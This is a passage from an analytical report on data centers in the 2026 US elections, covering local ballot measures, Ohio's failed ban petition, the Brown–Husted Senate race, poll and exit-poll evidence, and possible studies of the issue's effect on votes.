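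The result is better evidence that a town can reject a complicated rule than that Harwood wants more data centers, so the several headlines that called it a vote in favor of data centers were misleading. The measure would not have affected Polaris Forge 2, and Hankey's main objection was to the cost of reviews, so a resident who disliked data centers could still have voted against it. But the measure also gave people a chance to protest against how the city had approved the project, and only 105 voted for it.

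### The petition for a statewide ban in Ohio

The group Conserve Ohio wanted a statewide vote in November on a constitutional amendment banning new data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit is about five times the average for existing American data centers.

Ohio's attorney general approved the petition for signature gathering on 26 March, and the group needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July. It had 76,626 about ten days before the deadline and gave up on the 2026 ballot, according to The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026). It now aims for the November 2027 ballot.

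Meeting the next deadline may be difficult too. At last spring's pace, the group would reach 413,000 signatures around the middle of 2027, about when the deadline is likely to fall, with no extras to replace any that officials reject. The requirement is also rising, because Ohio sets it at 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reported that turnout in November was a record.

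The failure is not good evidence that Ohioans oppose a ban. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% in favor of a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Collecting hundreds of thousands of signatures in about three months usually takes a lot of money or a very large organization, whatever the public thinks.

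Nine Ohio communities passed measures modeled on the proposal, and Conserve Ohio used the results to call on state legislators to halt all data center development for 12 months.

### What the votes add to the polls

The 73% vote for restriction is close to the 75% opposition that Heatmap found nationally in August, which suggests that opposition holds up fairly well when the decision has consequences. Unlike poll respondents, many of these voters were making law, and in some places they were turning down investment and tax revenue. They also had weeks to hear from both sides.

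Several votes had immediate effects on developers. Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* that a ban in Trenton, Ohio, stopped the city from annexing 600 acres for an Amazon project. The ban also left the future of a second data center, already under construction, in doubt. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% voted to ban data centers. Smartland Energy, which had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant there to supply one, said it respected the outcome.

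Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centers by two to one. The VW Independent reported that they also recalled three city commissioners who had backed a data center for Meta a year earlier, including the mayor and vice mayor. Council members elsewhere who are considering similar projects will probably pay more attention to those recalls than to another national survey.

The day after the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America published a "good actor pledge". Its members promised to be open about their projects, invest in communities and avoid draining local power and water supplies. The pledge came out so quickly that the group must have prepared most of it before the results. It is therefore better evidence of how worried the industry already was than of how the votes changed its behavior.

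### Why the results do not describe the whole country

The 260,000 votes equal about 0.2% of those cast in the 2022 midterms. Ohio had 21 of the 47 measures. Ballotpedia's list includes none in Texas or in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state.

The places that voted were also not a random sample, because someone usually has to organize a petition, and people do that where many of their neighbors are already angry. In Wilmington, the strength of the opposition was clear from the number of signatures months before the vote. Angela Huffman, who helped organize the petition in Upper Sandusky, told the Ohio Capital Journal that people there already knew about the issue and that the challenge was reaching them in time.

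Some petitions never led to a vote, so they are not counted in the 46-to-1 result. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the about 5,000 signatures they needed, which may mean opposition was weaker there. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the law did not allow a referendum on tax incentives for a data center, and that ruling is not evidence of public opinion in the city.

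State law also affects where people can vote on data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counts 23 states that let citizens put measures on the ballot. It reports that communities across the country turned to local measures after Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium.

Officials put some measures on the ballot themselves, as in Boulder City, Nevada, where voters refused to allow data centers in part of a valley outside the city. The bias toward places with organized opposition may be smaller in those cases. Opposition is also common in places that held no vote, as the Bowling Green poll and the national surveys show. The selection of towns therefore probably widened the margins but is unlikely to have created the opposition.

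Voters had also backed restrictions in all six local measures decided earlier in 2026. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December on whether to prohibit data centers.

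## Whether the issue changed votes for candidates

Sherrod Brown won the Ohio Senate race by 5.3 percentage points. Data centers may have added to that margin, but the evidence that they decided the race is weak. Brown led in public polls before he first ran television ads about data centers, and his gain since 2024 was about as large as the national swing to Democrats. The local ballot measures don't show whether the issue changed votes for Senate, because a voter could support both a ban on data centers and Jon Husted.

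### The Ohio polls and the result

Brown won the final count by 5.3 points, with 2,354,302 votes (50.2%) to Husted's 2,104,029 (44.9%). Election-night reports showed a smaller lead because officials were still counting. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson, 2026) reported a lead of 1.9 points with 88% of the estimated vote counted, and *Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown makes comeback with Senate win* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) reported 2.1 points with 87% counted. To produce the final margin, the last eighth of the vote must have favored Brown by about 30 points, which is plausible if much of it came from large cities.

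The polls had been moving toward Brown for a year. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Ohio 2026* (2025) reported that Husted led by six points in an Emerson College poll in August 2025. His lead was three points in December, according to Emerson College Polling's *Trump Approval Underwater Among Ohio Voters* (2025). WYSU's *New poll shows races for Ohio governor and U.S. Senate* (2026) reported a dead heat in April 2026. By the start of June, Brown led by eight points among 1,015 registered voters, according to Fox News' *Democratic unity, Republican crossovers shape Ohio Senate race* (2026). Later that month, AARP (2026), which represents older Americans, put his lead at three.

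Fox News polled again in August, about three weeks after Brown's data center advertisements began. Blanton (2026), in *Economic anxiety and candidate concerns define Ohio Senate race*, reported that Brown again led Husted by eight points among 1,008 registered voters. Each candidate's share was unchanged from the previous poll, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown leads Jon Husted in Ohio Senate poll*.

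This is the most useful comparison in the Ohio polling because the same pollster surveyed voters before and after the attack aired on television. It shows no sign that the advertisements widened Brown's lead. But the margin of error on a change in the lead between two polls of this size is more than eight points, so Fox could have missed a real gain of several points. Republican groups were also advertising heavily, so Brown might have lost ground without the attack.

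Polls taken after the NRSC's memo don't show a growing lead. They include two by Bowling Green State University (2026), one in Marist Poll's *Midterm Elections in Ohio, September 2026* (2026), a Fox News poll reported in Political Wire's *Sherrod Brown Leads in Ohio Senate Race* (2026), and a survey of 2,090 likely voters, *Ohio General Election 2026* (2026).

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Brown | Husted | Lead, points |
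| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 28 May–1 June | 53% | 45% | 8 |
| AARP | June | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| Fox News | August | 53% | 45% | 8 |
| BGSU | 1–10 September | 48% | 45% | 3 |
| Marist Poll | 24–27 September | 51% | 43% | 8 |
| BGSU | 29 September–9 October | 48% | 42% | 6 |
| Fox News | October | 52% | 47% | 5 |
| *Ohio General Election 2026* | 26–29 October | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| Final count | 3 November | 50.2% | 44.9% | 5.3 |

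Brown led by an average of 6.3 points in the three summer polls before the memo and 4.8 points in the five polls after it. The later average was close to the result. Fox News switched from registered to likely voters in October, which could explain some of the drop in its polls. The NRSC's private polling had the race tied in August, so either its sample favored Husted more than most public samples did or it picked up something the public polls missed.

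### Trump, prices and the national swing

Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11.2 points in 2024, but in a Fox News poll in June 2026, 57% of the state's voters viewed him unfavorably and 42% favorably. In the network's survey of the 2024 electorate, 46% had viewed him unfavorably and 52% favorably. More voters worried that Husted was too close to Trump (46%) than that Brown was too liberal (39%). In September, 41% told Marist Poll that their vote for Congress would be mainly against Trump, and 25% said mainly for him. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, told Stevenson before the election that the biggest factor was that "Trump's popularity has plummeted".

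In June, 43% of voters named inflation as the most important issue in their Senate vote, more than named any other issue, and those voters favored Brown by 14 points. Inflation and the other issues that Fox News reported, from healthcare to crime, account for 98% of answers, and data centers are not among them. When BGSU let people name three issues in October, 39% chose the economy, 30% inflation, and 28% each government corruption and health care. Navigator Research's *Expanding the Battleground* (2026) found in August that 48% of respondents across Ohio, Alaska, Iowa and Texas put the cost of living among their top five issues, and 47% put corruption there.

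Data centers can't be fully separated from these explanations. In March, 56% of likely Ohio voters called energy costs an extremely important concern, and they blamed data centers along with a lack of supply, according to EMC Research's *Ohio Voter Survey Results* (2026). Brown's attack connected data centers to electricity bills and to tax breaks for large corporations. Someone who found it convincing might well tell a pollster that the election was about inflation or corruption, so questions about the top issue won't count that voter as concerned about data centers.

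Comparing Brown's gain with the gains of other Democrats is a better way to look for a special effect in Ohio. Brown lost by 3.6 points in 2024, so his margin improved by nine points in two years. In an October 2024 Marist Poll, a majority of Ohio's registered voters wanted a Republican in the House and 46% wanted a Democrat. By September 2026 they preferred the Democrat, 50% to 47%, a swing of roughly eight points or more. Nationally, Republicans won the House vote by between two and three points in 2024, while a BGSU poll of likely voters around the start of September 2026 had Democrats ahead by seven, which would be a swing of nearly ten points.

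Brown therefore gained about what an ordinary Democrat could have expected. However, he was a sitting senator in 2024 and a challenger in 2026, and losing the advantages of office may have hidden some gain from data centers. Democrats also attacked data centers in many other states, so the national swing could already include part of the issue's effect.

The race for governor of Ohio offers a comparison. Both candidates wanted to stop projects until developers offered better terms, so Amy Acton had less room than Brown to attack an opponent's position. If data centers hurt Husted in particular, Brown's lead over him should have been much larger than Acton's lead over Vivek Ramaswamy. In the June Fox News poll, it was seven points larger. By October, it was three points larger in Fox News' polling, the two leads were equal in BGSU's, and *Ohio General Election 2026* reported a lead for Acton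 four points larger than Brown's. Brown's advantage over Acton shrank during the months when he was advertising on data centers. But Acton was becoming better known over the same months, and Ramaswamy's ties to the technology industry may have hurt him too.

Acton also won, and Democrats took every statewide office on the Ohio ballot except auditor. Zuckerman and Tobias noted that Democrats also gained Senate seats in Texas, North Carolina and South Carolina. Husted had faced most of the broadcast ads against data centers in Senate races through late August, but he was one of several Republicans who lost in a bad year for the party.

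### What voters told exit pollsters

In an exit poll, interviewers at a sample of polling places ask some voters to fill in a short questionnaire as they leave. Pollsters reach early and mail voters by phone, online or at early voting sites, then adjust the answers to match the official count. NBC and CBS have long shared the cost of one exit poll and published the results separately. In most recent elections, the Associated Press (AP) has relied more on phone and online surveys of registered voters.

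Lundry reports that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community in both the NBC and CBS surveys, as did about three-quarters in the AP survey. The NBC and CBS figures may be a single measurement published twice, but 76% is close to the 75% who opposed a local data center in BGSU's September poll in Ohio.

The surveys look far less consistent on whether the issue mattered:

| Survey | Question | Answer |
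| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | Importance of AI and data centers to the vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Importance of AI data centers to the vote | About 25% crucial |
| CBS exit poll | Importance of AI data centers to the vote | Major factor for over half |
| NBC poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% data centers |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |

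The 56% and the 3% can both be accurate, because the exit polls let people rate each issue separately, while a voter can name only one issue as the most important. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. Those shares add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues that highly.

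People have drawn overly strong conclusions from each number. Before the election, commentators cited the 3% who put data centers first in NBC's October poll as proof that the issue didn't matter. Reason replied that practically nobody would have named data centers in 2024, and that voters who chose the cost of living may have had electricity bills in mind. Small groups of voters can also decide close races. Husted would have won if about 125,000 Ohioans, 2.7% of everyone who voted, had switched to him from Brown. But for data centers to explain his loss, the people who put them first would have to include many who would otherwise have voted Republican, and people with that priority were probably already more Democratic than average.

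A high rating doesn't show that an issue changed a vote either. A lifelong Democrat can sincerely call data centers crucial and still have been certain to vote for Brown. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. The voting pattern doesn't establish that. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. If equal numbers from each party voted, and everyone stayed loyal, Democrats would still win 58% of the opponents:

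87 ÷ (87 + 62) ≈ 58%

The same poll has stronger evidence that the issue had little effect on how some people voted. Most Republicans objected to a data center in their area and then voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. To find voters who changed sides, a pollster would need to know how the same people planned to vote before they heard about data centers.

### How wording moved the answer by 24 points

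TrueDot included a split-sample experiment in its October survey for OpenAI to test how much people exaggerate an issue's influence when a pollster asks about it. It asked a random half of respondents directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% of them said "a lot" or "some."

The other half first answered whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Chance can't plausibly explain a 24-point gap between two halves of nearly 1,000 people each.

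The direct question is worded as if data centers had some influence and only the amount is unknown. Many people have an opinion on data centers, remember that a candidate shared it, and credit the issue with some influence. The yes-or-no question makes it easy to report no influence, perhaps slightly too easy, since a tired respondent can say no to avoid another question. The true share who felt influenced could therefore be between 33% and 57%.

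OpenAI had an obvious interest in a low number and could have kept an unwelcome survey private. This is a reason to be cautious about the 3%, which depends on the 15 issues TrueDot listed. OpenAI's interest is less of a problem for the experiment, because both halves had the same sponsor. NBC's 56% is very close to the result of TrueDot's direct question, so the exit poll results may also include a good deal of polite agreement.

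Even the 33% figure relies on people's own judgment that the issue influenced them, and it includes people whose existing choice it reinforced. TrueDot also found that 28% said a feeling that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. A candidate could have used the issue to win support from voters who felt ignored by promising residents a say, without promising to stop construction.

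### Did Democrats win the argument?

After the election, Climate Power, which had urged Democrats in August to campaign against data centers, published evidence that its advice had worked. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a Hart Research survey found voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. Climate Power said neither party had an edge in August. Voters also agreed, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people.

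Party preference is the confounding factor here, because people who have decided to vote for a Democrat tend to say that Democrats are better on most issues, including ones they have hardly thought about. In the national BGSU poll, likely voters preferred Democrats on 12 of 14 policy areas. But Democrats' largest lead in that poll was 22 points, on making health care affordable, so a 21-point lead on data centers is more than general goodwill would usually produce. Democrats probably persuaded people that they were the tougher party on data centers, but that does not establish that they gained votes. The agree-or-disagree wording about Republicans' priorities also encourages partisans on both sides to answer out of party loyalty.

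Hart also found that voters blamed data centers more than any other factor for worsening energy prices. In the Center for American Progress research described earlier, data centers ranked fourth among the causes of rising utility costs. The surveys covered different voters and probably offered different lists of causes, so opinion may have shifted less than the change in rank suggests. If the shift is real, it is the best support for the idea that data centers influenced voters through the cost of living.

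Climate Power, citing AdImpact, put spending on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers at $311 million in 137 races, including $234 million by Democrats and $71 million by Republicans. NPR's count through August was just over $45 million. If the two counts used similar rules, about 85% of the money was spent after August, which is difficult to reconcile with reports that candidates were dropping the subject. The spending doesn't show that the advertisements persuaded voters. Ohio's Senate race attracted more than $500 million in advertising of all kinds, and in October 60% of likely voters there told BGSU that the negative tone made them tune out campaign advertisements.

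The only published attempt to connect the advertisements with results is an analysis Dave Vorland posted on X the day after the election. It found that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason, which reported the finding without figures, suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, leaving Democrats with less of a contrast.

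A simpler problem with Vorland's comparison is that candidates don't choose their advertisements at random. If Democrats in Republican-leaning districts attacked data centers because the issue appeals to voters in both parties, while those in safe seats talked about health care, the first group would win fewer votes even if every advertisement helped. A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with the result predicted by the district's past voting, but it still wouldn't account for candidates who turned to the issue because they were already losing.

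### Defeated incumbents and the Wisconsin primary

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) compared Republican losses with the magazine's earlier ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 had booster scores. The article put the share of defeated Republican senators with booster scores at 60%, but its own count was two of five, or 40%. The higher figure seems to include Senator Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek listed separately as the largest recipient of AI industry donations.

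The share of boosters among Republicans who won is missing. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include 12 boosters on average, and at least 13 about 40% of the time. If only half were boosters, the group would include at least 13 less than 1% of the time. Newsweek did publish average scores on data centers, which were 3.64 out of 5 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. That suggests favorable views were common among Republicans, so the 13 losers may not have been unusual.

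A comparison with the winners would still need care, because Republicans in safe districts keep their seats whatever they think of AI. It would be more useful to compare boosters and skeptics in districts that were about equally close in 2024. Labels based on votes and statements about AI in general can also miss a recent change on data centers. Gabe Evans of Colorado, one of the defeated boosters, had led the Ratepayer Protection Act through the House six weeks earlier. Voters may not have noticed either a candidate's general record on AI or a recent change on data centers.

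In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Graham after running advertisements about "Data Center Darline". Newsweek reported that Graham had taken $4.5 million from the AI industry. The advertisements also presented Graham as Trump's puppet and as indifferent to living costs, so the result alone can't show which of these accusations voters cared about.

Both sides can also cite Francesca Hong's narrow loss to David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Supporters of moratoriums can say that Hong's call for one nearly carried an outsider to victory, while opponents can say that Democrats rejected it. But Hong, a democratic socialist, differed from Crowley on much else, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of her position on data centers. Crowley's voters didn't necessarily favor data centers either, since he wanted communities to be able to veto them.

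A conjoint experiment, the method used in the German study, could separate the effect of a candidate's position on data centers from the effects of other traits. Researchers would ask Democrats to choose between invented candidates who differ in ideology, experience and data center policy. If supporting a moratorium helped a moderate candidate as much as a socialist one, Hong's defeat would be weak evidence about the policy's effect on votes. Like the message tests, though, the experiment would draw attention to positions that voters in a real primary may never learn about.

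### Studies that could settle the question

A randomized field experiment would be the most convincing test for the general election. A campaign could pick 400 similar precincts, send half of them mail about data centers, and send the rest mail about another subject. Precinct results are public, so nobody would have to rely on voters' accounts of their own motives. If results in such precincts usually fall within about three points of what past votes predict, 200 precincts in each group would give a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. If the other mail covered a strong alternative, such as prescription drug prices, the experiment would also test the NRSC's claim that the data center attack beat the traditional ones.

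Campaigns can't run that experiment after an election, but researchers can still learn something from Ohio, where Brown was on the ballot in both 2024 and 2026. They could compare the change in his vote in towns near proposed data centers with the change in similar towns farther away. If Brown gained nine points statewide but 14 near the proposed sites, local opposition would be a likely reason for the difference. The comparison would measure only the local part of the effect, because people across the state saw the television advertisements.

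Researchers could test whether advertisements about data centers changed votes by comparing similar neighboring counties in different television markets. These counties get their local stations from different cities, and campaigns buy different amounts of advertising in each market. The comparison would work only if the campaigns' other advertisements didn't vary in the same way.

A panel survey that interviewed the same people in June, September and November could show whether Husted supporters who turned against data centers later turned against Husted. These voters might also have become unhappy with Trump in the same months, so the survey should track their views of him and the economy too. None of the exit polls can show these changes, because they record each voter's views only once.

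Brown's seat is on the ballot again in 2028, which gives both parties a reason to plan such tests before the advertising begins.

### The first weeks after the election

The NRSC had predicted that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere would avoid the next project. Many people did blame data centers. The Sumter Item's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026), an article from The Conversation, called the results a stunning rebuke to the AI industry. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption" and described data centers as an example of both. Lundry thought the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it voters could see. Politicians can find support for either reading, and risk-averse officials may avoid projects without waiting for a better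 study.

Early signs point to tougher conditions for data centers more than to a general refusal. An AP report carried by PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers had ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised to halt new approvals. Abbott had moved against the industry in August and still lost, although he faced the same national swing as Husted.

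On 23 November Climate Power counted at least 14 sitting Democratic governors who had acted or proposed rules to make data centers use clean energy and cover their own costs, and nine newly elected ones who had promised similar steps, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. The group wants such rules, so it had reason to count generously. The policies it praised still allow construction. Virginia Governor Abigail Spanberger's framework gives data centers that invest in clean power priority access to the grid, which suggests she is not trying to avoid the industry. Climate Power urged the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to adopt national rules on costs, clean energy and community consent, and to investigate the administration's tax breaks and pollution exemptions for data centers.

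Not all local officials in Ohio withdrew support for data centers after Husted lost. Pike County's commissioners approved the proposed terms for SB Energy's campus 15 days later. That project was already under way and promised the county an unusual amount of money, so approval was easier to win there than it would be in a county considering its first data center in 2027.

Companies relied mainly on promises and publicity, such as Infrastructure for America's pledge and the Data Center Coalition's advertisements. Investors seem to have been more alarmed. CBS News titled a video "Stock market plummets as Americans rebuke data center development". But share prices react to many things, including a change of control in Congress, and a bad week for technology stocks doesn't mean developers have canceled any projects.

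Most of the winners take office in January, and state legislatures will then begin work on the bills candidates promised. The better way to test the NRSC's prediction will be to compare the share of applications that elected boards approve in 2027 with the share approved before the election, in places where developers offer similar terms.
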